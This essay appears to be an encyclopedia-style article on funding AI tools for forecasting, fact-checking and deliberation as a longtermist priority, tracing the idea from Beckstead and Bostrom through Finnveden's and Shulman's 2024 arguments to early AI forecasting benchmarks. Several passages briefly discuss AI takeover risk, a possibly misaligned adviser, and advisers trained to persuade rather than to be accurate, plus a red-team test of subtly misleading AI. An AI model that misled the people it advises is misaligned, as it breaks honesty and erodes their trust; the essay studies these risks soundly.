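# AI tools for better reasoning and collective decisions as a longtermist funding priority

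## What the idea is and where it came from before 2024

Since 2023, some researchers and funders who care about the long-run future have argued for building AI systems that help people forecast, check claims, deliberate and run institutions. They want these tools in use before more dangerous applications of AI arrive. They use "epistemics" to mean how people and institutions form beliefs and find out what is true. "AI for epistemics" covers both making AI systems themselves better at leading people to true beliefs and building tools on those systems that help users reason and learn. Proponents usually also discuss coordination tools, which use AI to help groups negotiate, reach agreements and check that the parties keep them.

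Suppose, for example, that a company announces an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a minister has six weeks to decide whether to restrict its release. A forecasting tool would estimate the probability of a major attack on infrastructure within a year if the government restricts the model, and the probability if it does not. The difference between the two matters for the decision. The company's lobbyists claim that a restriction would achieve nothing because a foreign rival already sells an equivalent model. A fact-checking tool would trace the claim about the rival to its origin and report how good the evidence for it is.

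Neither tool settles how much risk the public ought to bear for the benefits. To help decide that, the minister might hold a structured deliberation in which several hundred citizens, security staff and software firms write statements and vote on one another's, while software looks for proposals endorsed by people who usually disagree. At any stage, an AI adviser could summarize the material, set out the options, point to considerations the staff had missed and perhaps recommend a course. The adviser is the hardest of these tools to check, because nobody will ever observe what would have happened under the option the minister rejected. Much of the later argument concerns when an official is justified in relying on such an adviser, and whether anyone can steer the tools toward good use when the lobbyists can use them too.

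### Longtermism, and two ways to affect the long run

Most people who want to fund such tools hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave it one of its fullest early defences in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that humanity may survive for millions of years or far longer, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He also argued that some actions open to people now could shift the course of that future by a small but not ridiculously small amount, and that making it a millionth better in expectation would be enough for the argument to hold. He concluded that, from a global perspective, what matters most is how actions affect that course. He called his support for this conclusion highly speculative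 and did not claim great confidence in it.

There are two broad ways of having such an effect, and one is to reduce existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined this as a risk that, if it happened, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently damage its potential. The definition therefore includes cases where a civilisation survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become.

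The other is a trajectory change, a lasting improvement or worsening in how good the long-run future is. One of Beckstead's examples is the US Constitution. A particular set of men settled on one text where they could easily have settled on another, the text still shapes government policy, and changing it is hard. He separated this from merely speeding development up. Had Thomas Edison not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, and the world would have moved along the same path with a delay. (Beckstead also counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. From here on the term has a narrower sense, which leaves out the prevention of extinction.)

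*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) reopened the question of how much a trajectory change could be worth. Let S be the probability that humanity avoids a future of roughly zero value, and let F be the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value is S × F. Removing all the risk would add (1 − S) × F, while making every surviving future as good as it could be would add S × (1 − F). With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, figures that MacAskill describes as close to his own views, the gains are 0.02 and 0.72, so the second is 36 times the first. The result depends heavily on F, which nobody has measured or could measure directly. MacAskill also grants that raising F is probably less tractable than raising S, and he considers this the strongest argument against his position.

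Better decision-making appeals to longtermists because it could raise both S and F. A government that forecasts well may act in time against an engineered pandemic, which raises S. One that reasons and deliberates well may make better choices about the rights of digital beings or the governance of space, which on MacAskill's view could raise F. If, purely for illustration, better institutions raised S from his starting value of 0.80 to 0.82 and F from 0.10 to 0.11, expected value would rise from 0.080 to about 0.090, with most of the gain coming from F. MacAskill's own near-term goal, which he calls "viatopia", covers both. It is a state of society in which existential risk is very low, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes. *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in the same Forethought series, lists using AI to improve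 humanity's decision-making among its cross-cutting measures, separate from those aimed at one particular danger.

The idea is older than the AI tools. Beckstead distinguished targeted attempts to shape the far future, such as deflecting an asteroid, from broad ones, such as better education, whose benefits nobody can foresee in detail. His talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) framed the choice as between working on specific pivotal challenges and raising humanity's capacity to deal with many. For trajectory changes, he leaned toward indirect methods because the significance of such changes is seldom predictable in advance. His thesis, from the same year, names improvements to education, science and political systems, and more generally "improving our collective wisdom as stewards of the future".

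The weakness of the broad approach is that its effects are hard to trace. Beckstead conceded that nobody knew how much the ripple effects of ordinary improvements shape the far future, or even how positive they are. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and Tarsney later found a gap between the minimal form of longtermism, which the standard arguments establish, and a more expansive form, which holds that there are many ways to improve the far future and that these determine the value of nearly all our choices. A person can therefore accept the case for preventing extinction and still doubt that a better fact-checker does much for the far future. The case for a tool that helps with the minister's decision about a dangerous model is stronger, because the tool bears more directly on a specific risk.

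### Differential development

The arguments above support building these tools at any time. The reason to build them this decade comes from differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to risky ones so that the protection arrives first.

Bostrom introduced the idea in his 2002 paper under the name "differential technological development". He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, his main worry at the time, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the means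 of attack. He counted developments that helped offence and defence equally as neutral, with some exceptions.

Bostrom then picked out a few technologies as especially worth promoting because they reduce a broad range of threats. He included intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance because they "can make us smarter individually and collectively" and make necessary regulation easier to enforce. He also included superintelligence, which among other things "could advise us on policy". This is an early sketch of the AI adviser. However, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early despite its dangers, while the later proposals aim at more modest tools that would help people prepare for it. A footnote gives the standard objection that enhanced intelligence can make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions and that dictatorial regimes can use surveillance. Bostrom judged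 the technologies worth promoting on balance, but he gave no argument that their benefits must outweigh their harms.

In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg later examined the premise about bans against the historical record. He writes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when the technology can be developed in small, cheap settings, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many parties are involved. Frontier AI has features from both lists. Training needs enormous data centres, but a trained model is easy to copy and the commercial incentives are very strong.

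Sandberg also used thought experiments to show how much the order of technologies can matter, though nobody chose the actual order. There was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long-range sea voyages, and if they had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics of the New World. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements in space by the time it could destroy itself on Earth.

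Until 2022 the idea circulated mainly among people already worried about existential risk. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues restated it for researchers and officials who work on innovation policy. They proposed delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and advancing three types that reduce it: safety technologies, which modify a risky technology, such as carbon capture on a power plant; defensive technologies; and substitutes, such as low-emission energy. The approach requires that someone can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and that someone can change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible.

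The claims in *Differential technology development* (2022) became more modest with revision. The original abstract presented a "responsible innovation principle", but by December 2023 this had become a "consideration", one lens among others and no substitute for wider governance. In a post announcing the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues credited the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), although the 2002 paper already has both the term and the argument.

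Tools for reasoning fit this scheme only loosely. A vaccine acts on the pathogen itself, whereas a forecasting system informs the people who decide how to respond and protects nobody unless they listen. Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in a broader definition of technology that would include "methods, techniques and institution design principles", and reasoning tools fit better under that definition. The first precondition is still a problem, because a tool that can explain evidence clearly might mislead people equally well, and anyone speeding up its development needs some assurance that it won't. The 2025 proposals to develop protective AI tools sooner were based on the same idea and inherited this problem.

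### Institutions, forecasters and the first tools

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, took an interest in the quality of institutional decisions well before it considered AI tools for improving them. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published a profile of "improving institutional decision-making" as a problem its readers might work on. The reasoning was close to Beckstead's: governments and other large bodies will handle most future crises, including ones nobody has thought of, so improving their general judgement should help in many of them.

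The best evidence that judgement could improve came from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of predictions from political experts over about two decades and found that the average expert did poorly, often no better than simple rules. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events and then revised them. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and others. The project identified a small group of "superforecasters" who stayed accurate from year to year, and found that brief training, teamwork and careful averaging of forecasts all improved accuracy. This research relied on a simple method of asking questions with clear deadlines, waiting for the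 answers, and scoring everyone with a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. The method gave judgmental forecasting (putting probabilities on events that large structured datasets alone cannot predict) a public record of success and failure.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a small longtermist grantmaker, discussed Tetlock's research in its grant report *November 2020* (2020). The fund manager Oliver Habryka wrote that the research had been quite influential on important decision-makers concerned with the long-term future. He thought its biggest problem was that all the tests covered short timescales, which left its implications beyond about five years very unclear. The fund offered David Bernard, a doctoral student in economics, up to $55,000 to study the problem. Bernard also pointed out in his application that Tetlock's tournaments tested forecasts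 of states, or what the world will look like, whereas a person choosing between actions needs forecasts of impacts, the difference that an action makes. He planned to collect forecasts of the results of randomised trials, where impacts are observable, over periods of one to 20 years. The minister's pair of probabilities is an impact forecast, and skill at forecasting states does not guarantee skill at forecasting impacts.

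Ought, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, approached the problem through machine learning. Its researchers wanted AI to help with questions that offer no quick answer to learn from, such as whether a policy will turn out well in 30 years. They broke hard questions into small steps that a person could inspect, and aimed to train and judge systems on those steps as well as the final result. This work led to Elicit, which began as a tool for recording probability forecasts. From 2021 Ought rebuilt it around language models (systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) as a research assistant that finds papers, summarises them and extracts their findings. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. It was probably the clearest working example of AI for epistemics before that label was common, though it served people reading scientific literature rather than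 government ministers.

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and co-authors, set out a standard for such systems. It distinguished truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means saying what one believes. Outsiders can check whether a system is truthful without knowing whether it has beliefs. Because demanding perfect accuracy would be unreasonable, the paper proposed that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", false statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false. Institutions would test systems before release and rule on disputed statements afterwards. The paper warned that a government or company could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. In 2024, co-author Lukas Finnveden argued for advancing AI's truth-finding abilities ahead of its other abilities.

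### Models and money

The models of that period were a poor basis for such tools. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked several language models 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family because they were better at reproducing what people commonly write. The questions were deliberately hard for models, so 58% understates how reliable the models were in ordinary use. Still, no ministry could have relied on an adviser that repeated misconceptions so often. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a marked improvement, but developers had less than a year before 2024 to find out what they could build with a stronger model.

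Funding was available, but under other headings. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of longtermist work, had supported the forecasting platform Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. According to *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick 2024), the AI governance team managed these grants until forecasting became a focus area with two full-time staff in January 2024. Even then, the stated aims were to get more decision-makers to use forecasting and to produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence their choices. Applicants who wanted to build an AI fact-checker or a deliberation tool still had to present it as forecasting, AI safety or something else.

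## The 2024 argument for advancing AI's truth-finding abilities first

In January 2024 Lukas Finnveden published a set of project lists for people who thought extremely capable AI might arrive within about ten years. He deliberately left out AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and engineered pandemics. On epistemics, *Project ideas* (Finnveden, 2024) argued that AI could soon have a huge influence on what people believe, and that people could still affect whether that influence was good. Finnveden credited many of the ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher whose own account of AI advice appeared that summer.

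### How AI could improve or worsen what people know

Finnveden saw three ways AI could help. Developers might become more confident that an AI system is trying to find and report the truth than anyone can be about a human expert, so people could safely hand difficult investigations to it. For some systems, that confidence would require significant progress on alignment. AI would also make careful investigation much cheaper. Societies already have some ability to agree when the evidence is overwhelming, and with enough cheap labour they might produce such evidence on much harder questions. Finally, researchers can control what information an AI system has been exposed to, which is hard to do with a person. They can give it questions whose answers it hasn't been exposed to and find out which ways of reasoning produce correct answers.

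He also saw three ways in which AI could do harm. First, a system that talks with people all over the world and learns from those conversations would have more practice at persuasion than any human has ever had. People's beliefs might then depend less on the truth and more on what the system's controllers want. Second, personal assistants could filter what their owners read. Some owners will ask for protection from views they now find reprehensible, including correct ones, and may never change their minds again. Third, groups have so far needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but if AI makes all the decisions that matter, people's own beliefs can get worse without them losing power. Finnveden said he didn't know how important this pressure had been, since religions with many false beliefs have spread widely.

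These lists don't show whether the overall effect will be good, since the same abilities can be used for both investigation and propaganda. The case for acting therefore depends on timing, and Finnveden gave two reasons for urgency.

Finnveden's first reason is that people will need good advice soon. Very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power, so he thought most of that risk came from people underestimating it, and that excellent, trusted analysis would reduce it significantly. He also wanted advice on the treatment of digital minds and on how nations could coordinate if AI progress suddenly accelerated. Leaving such questions until AI can help answer them works only if the help arrives before the problems do, and he doubted that this would happen by default. He acknowledged that advice about misalignment is suspect if it comes from an AI system that may be misaligned, but he thought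 it plausible that people would for a time have trustworthy systems at one level of ability while still worrying about more capable ones.

The second reason is that early choices may persist. If people's judgement gets bad enough, they may lose the ability to recognise better sources and switch to them. Reputation also takes time to build, so an institution that needs to be trusted in ten years may have to start now. Finnveden's third mechanism is a "veil of ignorance". On many controversies nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will support, so people of all parties might agree now to give those methods weight. Once the answers are known, the losing side has a reason to deny that the methods are reliable.

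One of his proposals, which relies directly on this veil, is a non-partisan government agency that would use frontier AI to advise on policy. He modelled it on the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s to make Congress less dependent on the executive branch's budget office. The agency would reduce officials' reliance on AI companies' own advisers and make it harder for a sitting government to build a partisan agency. He also suggested tools to explain difficult events quickly to civil servants, and laws against bad persuasion. These might require AI content paid for by a political campaign to cite sources for its claims, or to take consistent positions with different users.

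### Shulman on AI advice in government

Finnveden's first reason for urgency assumes that better advice would lead to better decisions. In a July 2024 podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, Shulman gave the most detailed account of how that might happen, using the COVID-19 pandemic as his main example.

Shulman began with the years before COVID-19, when experts knew that pandemics recur and that a coronavirus was a leading candidate to cause one. The eventual damage exceeded $10 trillion. Even a 1% yearly chance of such a loss has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, about what Shulman thought worth spending on prevention. An AI adviser that leaders trusted could have made this case before the outbreak. Once the outbreak began in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play it down to protect their careers. With honest AI advice,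 they could have reported it and cited the advice as their justification, while AI systems working for the national leadership could have pieced together what was happening from scattered reports.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the AI adviser could have exposed the delays in American testing, argued for far more spending on early vaccine production, and identified the regulatory steps holding up trials. Politicians could cite the advice to deflect blame if a vaccine they had paid for turned out to be useless. They would also look worse if they ignored a well-known best estimate and things went wrong. He thought that if even 5% of voters took such estimates seriously, they could have an enormous political effect as swing voters.

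Shulman gave a technical explanation of why rival parties would accept the same answers. Computer scientists on the left and right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability methods, which examine a neural network's internal representations, to find which claims the model encodes as true. If both models yield the same answer, even someone who doesn't understand the technology has evidence that the answer doesn't come from one party's bias. Shulman compared this to scientists of different religions agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived.

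The COVID-19 example has the benefit of hindsight. Shulman could choose policies now known to have been good, whereas an adviser in early 2020 would have had to give probabilities and would have got some things wrong. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the harder problem that politics is also about power. In the example, getting a vaccine out quickly served both the public and a president seeking re-election, but an opposition party could equally ask its adviser how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answered that many people would find such sabotage horrifying, and that it usually works because voters blame the wrong people, a mistake honest AI would help them avoid. This answer is reasonable if enough voters use and trust honest AI, but he was trying to explain how that would come about.

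He was more cautious about the early period, when the advice would matter most. Once the technology matured, each party could train and check its own adviser, but before then one company or country may be well ahead and unwilling to let rivals inspect its model. He gave the example of someone asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting a recommendation that favours OpenAI. A minister deciding whether to restrict a dangerous model would face much the same problem if the only good adviser came from the company that made it.

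### The August essay, premise by premise

Finnveden returned to the subject in August with *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought. He was most confident that AI's influence on knowledge will eventually be huge. AI will automate both producing and communicating knowledge, and it will be cheap to copy. If developers learn to train systems that reliably seek the truth, people will also be able to delegate more to them than they now delegate to one another.

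Finnveden then argued that accurate beliefs are especially valuable around the time transformative AI arrives, because most of the risk comes from "unforced errors". He wrote that his own probability of AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is a personal judgement, and it assumes that people actually hold accurate beliefs, which takes much more than a good tool. A government may also understand the risk and still race to build dangerous AI, because it thinks losing to a rival would be nearly as bad as a takeover. Finnveden recognised this, but was fairly optimistic that states would find a way to stop racing if all of them put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. The extent to which better epistemics can reduce the risk depends heavily on whether he is right.

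Finnveden divided the work into two categories. The first is to raise AI's epistemic capabilities relative to its other capabilities, and to measure them. The second is to help what AI discovers spread and receive the right amount of trust. This requires openness about how an AI system reached a result, little censorship of what it finds, and several institutions with different political loyalties that can check it. Independent evaluators could publish how often popular systems make false statements, or whether they contradict themselves when talking to different audiences. They could also test whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related matters with a system. Finnveden wrote much less about the second category, but said this was an accident of how the essay came about and didn't mean he thought it less important.

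The premise most specific to his argument is that developers can speed up some AI abilities more than others. He contrasted "understanding-loaded" tasks, where success depends mostly on understanding and predicting the world, with building new technology. The first group includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and the second includes coding, AI research, biological research and making robots. He suspected, but was not confident, that it would be good for understanding to get ahead of building, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands.

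Feedback is the main reason to expect understanding to lag behind building. Developers can improve a model by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempt and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Tests can often score a program within seconds, so developers can repeat this process a huge number of times. A forecast about next year takes a year to score, and nobody can ever fully score a recommendation to a minister. Finnveden listed three further differences: building tends to suit precise mathematical models, divides more easily into specialised parts and is less political. He granted that all four differences, including feedback, have exceptions.

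Slow feedback causes delay but, more seriously, it may lead developers to train a persuasive adviser instead of an accurate one. This could happen if they train on what they can measure, because it is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

Shulman thought the two sorts of ability were less separate. A coding system has to predict whether its program will crash, and AI companies already want to get rid of false answers because these make their products less useful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that much of what a good adviser needs is closely connected to making AI systems more capable in general. He saw long-range forecasting as more distinct. If he is right, commercial developers will supply much of what Finnveden wanted without philanthropic help. The neglected part is then smaller and consists of long-range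 questions, politically charged ones, and ways for outsiders to check the answers.

### The projects, and training in date order

Finnveden applied two tests to technical projects. The first is whether the work will still help later models. It comes from the "bitter lesson", the observation in AI research that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. A hand-designed forecasting procedure that helps today's model, for example, may be useless to the next one. The second test is whether industry already has strong reasons to do the work, as it does with AI agents that carry out long tasks. He expected many improvements that failed these tests to stop mattering after a couple of years.

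He then gave six kinds of project, in no particular order, although his introduction singles out two as good examples. One of these is to have AI systems write forecasting questions and later look up the answers, which would produce large amounts of data for training and testing. The other is to run experiments on which arguments, and which ways of breaking a question down, lead people toward the truth on matters that are hard to verify. The remaining four were:

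- building benchmarks for forecasting and similar tasks, since a good benchmark motivates developers and shows outsiders what AI can do;
- starting forecasting teams inside AI companies, or working closely with those companies, because outside projects may lose access to the best models;
- research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves and draw out what those systems know;
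- working out the practical details of "past-casting", which means asking a model to forecast past events that it hasn't yet learned about.

Past-casting avoids slow feedback. A model trained only on text from before 2020 can forecast events of 2023, and researchers can score the result immediately. Keeping later information out is difficult because web pages change after their publication date. An article dated 2019 may contain a correction from 2021 that reveals the answer. Finnveden suggested checking whether a page appears in an older copy of the web, reading its metadata, or having a model estimate its date. Mistaking a new page for an old one is the more serious error because it can reveal the outcome, whereas the opposite mistake only leaves the model with less to read.

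He also proposed sorting all of a model's training text by date and training on it in that order. At each stage, the model would not yet have seen text about later events, and one training run could produce many versions of the model, each trained on text up to a different date. It was unclear whether this would weaken the model's general abilities. Developers often train on the same text several times, so they would also have to decide whether to finish the repeats before moving to later text or spread them out over time. Because developers have to settle the order before an expensive run begins, he wanted small trials early.

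Scored examples would still be scarce for the largest questions, because there has been only one history. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of a model whose training data stops in 2002. If developers train it on whether there was a recession in 2008, the correction also changes its answers about unemployment and health in the following years, so those questions no longer provide a clean test. Unlike data on millions of individual lives, data on world events would not supply many nearly independent examples. Past-casting is therefore better for checking whether a way of reasoning works on large questions than for teaching a model how to answer them.

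Finnveden planned to use shorter forecasts to learn about longer ones. Models could learn to predict tomorrow's news from very many examples. Forecasts of one to 12 months would provide fewer examples, but enough to show which styles of reasoning do well. Beyond a year, he expected to rely on people to judge the reasoning, guided by what had worked over shorter periods. He added a hostile test in which one team makes the AI as subtly misleading as possible and researchers see whether the people it advises notice. If the AI fools those people about events a few months away, researchers should not assume that people would do better with forecasts a decade ahead.

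### Who would build it

In May, Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had presented the same idea as a business opportunity in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (Todd, 2024), also crediting it to Shulman. He advised founders to start with ordinary customers, for instance in finance, to gain money and credibility. They could then offer political leaders a free version, so that the leaders would already be using the tool for other questions when a sudden decision about AI came up. This would help the minister with six weeks to decide, who has little time to evaluate an unfamiliar adviser, but her trust would rest on the tool's performance on easier questions.

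Todd advised founders to avoid anything that the next generation of models would make obsolete, and to build products that improve as the models do. He also saw a trade-off between independence, which makes a tool trustworthy, and closeness to AI companies, which brings access to the best models and to the people making decisions.

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, was more doubtful about small organisations. In "My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics", a post from June 2024, he wrote that projects in this area were most likely to fail by having no impact. Companies might build the useful functions into their own models, and users might settle on one or two large systems and ignore the rest. He still found the area very promising. He imagined forecasting moving beyond tournaments between machines and into everyday software, where it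 could estimate how long a project would take or flag a doubtful assumption in a budget.

A reader of the post also objected that success can depend on thinking of a new approach, which a good forecast doesn't supply. Suppose the United States has failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecaster puts the chance of success this year at 10%. A new ambassador decides to visit every member of the country's parliament, which nobody has tried, and gets the agreement. The forecast may have been reasonable, but the idea of the visits mattered more. Gooen replied that language models can come up with ideas too. Still, a system that is excellent at comparing the minister's options could fail to notice a better one.

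### Do early choices last?

Finnveden called his arguments for persistence less solid than his arguments for importance, and they do look weak when applied to whether a particular tool will last. Companies replace their models every few months, and he says most short-term technical improvements will soon be irrelevant. Anything that persists will have to be outside the models, such as an institution, a law, a body of data or a habit.

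The Congressional Budget Office is the best example in support of Finnveden's view. Its staff and methods have changed greatly over half a century, but it has kept its reputation. In a survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that its forecasts had been credible and none disagreed. A public body that used AI could likewise change models and keep its reputation. But a track record earned with one model is weaker evidence about its successor, which may make different mistakes. A reputation that survives every replacement could therefore produce trust lock-in, where people keep relying on an adviser because it is already widely trusted, even though it doesn't deserve that trust or better advisers exist.

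Shulman made most of the case against persistence. He expects any very advanced society to have the technical means for excellent forecasting and public reasoning, just as it will have the germ theory of disease. He thinks that if something had prevented the scientific revolution, it would eventually have happened elsewhere or by another route. Scientific methods spread because people could see that they worked. His best guess was that AI would, on balance, greatly improve public understanding. The case is stronger when models are replaced quickly, because a bad standard has less time to become established before something visibly better appears.

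Good standards can also fail to catch on. Tetlock's forecasting methods had years of evidence behind them by 2024, but few institutions had adopted them. Finnveden thought AI forecasting would spread more easily because developers already score their models numerically, whereas established professions are slow to change. The veil of ignorance may also be thinner than he hoped. By the time of Shulman's interview, Elon Musk was already promoting his chatbot Grok as more honest than its competitors and politically different from them. And nothing stops a party that has agreed to trust AI methods from changing its mind when it dislikes the result.

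Shulman observed that even very partisan news outlets rarely invent sources, because others can easily catch them, but that misleading people through a selection of true stories remains common. By analogy, a rule that an AI adviser must cite real documents has a good chance of lasting, but a requirement to be fair will probably erode because it is much harder to enforce.

The strongest argument for persistence is that bad habits can reinforce themselves. Suppose a religious community sets its members' assistants to screen out arguments against its beliefs. When a better model arrives, the community can give it the same instruction, and the new model will follow it more effectively. The members are also less likely to hear why they should remove the filter. Shulman described a similar process in dictatorships, where a ruling party uses AI to strengthen loyalty, applies it to its own officials,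 and ends up with leaders who believe the propaganda. Replacing the model does not stop this process and may strengthen it.

An open institution has no comparable protection, since its users can hear criticism and leave. If persistence is the main reason for acting early, preventing closed systems of belief probably deserves more effort than being first with an excellent adviser. The other reason for urgency applies even if the tools do not last. If the minister makes an irreversible mistake about a dangerous model, the effects will continue long after the advisers available to her are obsolete.

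## AI forecasters from 2024 to 2026

AI forecasters have the clearest record of the tools in this field, because their forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Finnveden expected skills like forecasting to lag behind coding, but they still improved quickly. In early 2024, a leading system did noticeably worse than the combined forecasts of people on public forecasting websites. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as some of the best human forecasters on questions that close within a few months. There is much less evidence about how well they answer the questions that a government minister would most want to ask.

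### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a research process. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system step by step, and many later systems have a similar outline.

The process starts with a precise question. Forecasting websites give each question background, dates and resolution criteria, which define what will count as a yes. One question in the study was whether SpaceX's Starship would achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023. The criteria required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power, so a system that overlooked the word "intact" would be forecasting a different event.

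Next, the system searches for news, using queries based on the question itself and on smaller, related questions. For an election, the direct query finds polls, while the smaller questions lead to articles about campaign finances and the economy. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words and summarises the useful ones. The forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries.

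The prompt then tells the model to reason in writing by restating the question, giving arguments for and against the event, weighing them and settling on a first probability. The model must then check whether it is over- or underconfident and consider the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If governments have met three of the last 20 deadlines of a certain kind, for example, the base rate is 15%, and the model needs a specific reason to move far from it.

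Single estimates are erratic, so the system produces six and combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers. Three come from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues trained further. To make the training data, they generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning about older questions and kept the 13,253 that led to forecasts more accurate than the human crowd's but within 15 percentage points of them. Without the 15-point limit, they might have taught the model to be overconfident.

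Many developers now add a final step called Platt scaling, which corrects a system's probabilities using its past results. Suppose events that a system gave an 80% chance have happened about 89% of the time. Platt scaling could correct this by raising the odds to the power of 1.5, which turns 4 to 1 (80%) into 8 to 1 (89%). The same rule turns 20% into 11% and leaves 50% unchanged. Some developers also cap their forecasts below 100%, because misreading one question and giving a near-certain forecast can cancel a season's gains in score.

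Since 2024, systems have also begun to search repeatedly, choosing each search based on what they have already found. They often combine models from different companies, whose errors are less alike. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that prize-winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament called a model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. It also estimates that good scaffolding improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. This fits Finnveden's warning about hand-designed procedures, since the next few models may erase the advantage of a better scaffold.

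### What a Brier score measures

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can get 0.25 without knowing anything about the subject. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and claiming 90% would raise that to 0.17.

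A forecaster can be well calibrated and still score poorly. If 50 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives 80% to 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is better, at 0.16, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Halawi and colleagues' system was well calibrated but less accurate than the crowd. It rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the crowd was confident that an event would not happen. The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

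Brier scores can be compared only on the same questions or after adjusting for difficulty. If just 10% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks excellent. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that a simple forecaster built on Google's PaLM 2 model appeared to do well, probably because the model tended to give low probabilities.

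### The 2024 comparisons with human crowds

Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. They had the system make forecasts as if on several past dates and tried to show it only news from before each date. They compared its forecasts with each platform's crowd forecast, which is usually more accurate than those of individual members.

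The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. Without the extra training the system scored 0.186, and without the extra training or the news it scored 0.206, so most of the improvement came from reading the news. It compared best with the crowd when the crowd was unsure. On recently opened questions with at least five relevant articles and a crowd forecast between 30% and 70%, it narrowly beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, but these were only 22% of the forecasts. A weighted average of the two, with the crowd counting four times as much, scored 0.146 on the full set, which suggests that the system's forecasts contained a little information that the crowd's didn't.

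That same month, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a crowd of language models could forecast well without a purpose-built search system. The researchers put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 models, three times each, and compared the median answer with the median forecast of the tournament's human entrants, 925 of whom made at least one forecast. The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant.

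This is weak evidence that the two were equally good. With only 31 questions, a further test could rule out only gaps in score of about 0.08 or more, which is larger than the models' lead over someone who answers 50% to everything. The models' forecasts also leaned toward yes, averaging 57% when only 14 of the 31 events happened. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the combined 12, although that difference could also be due to chance. GPT-4 and Claude 2 both improved when Schoenegger and colleagues showed them the human median, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate.

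### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

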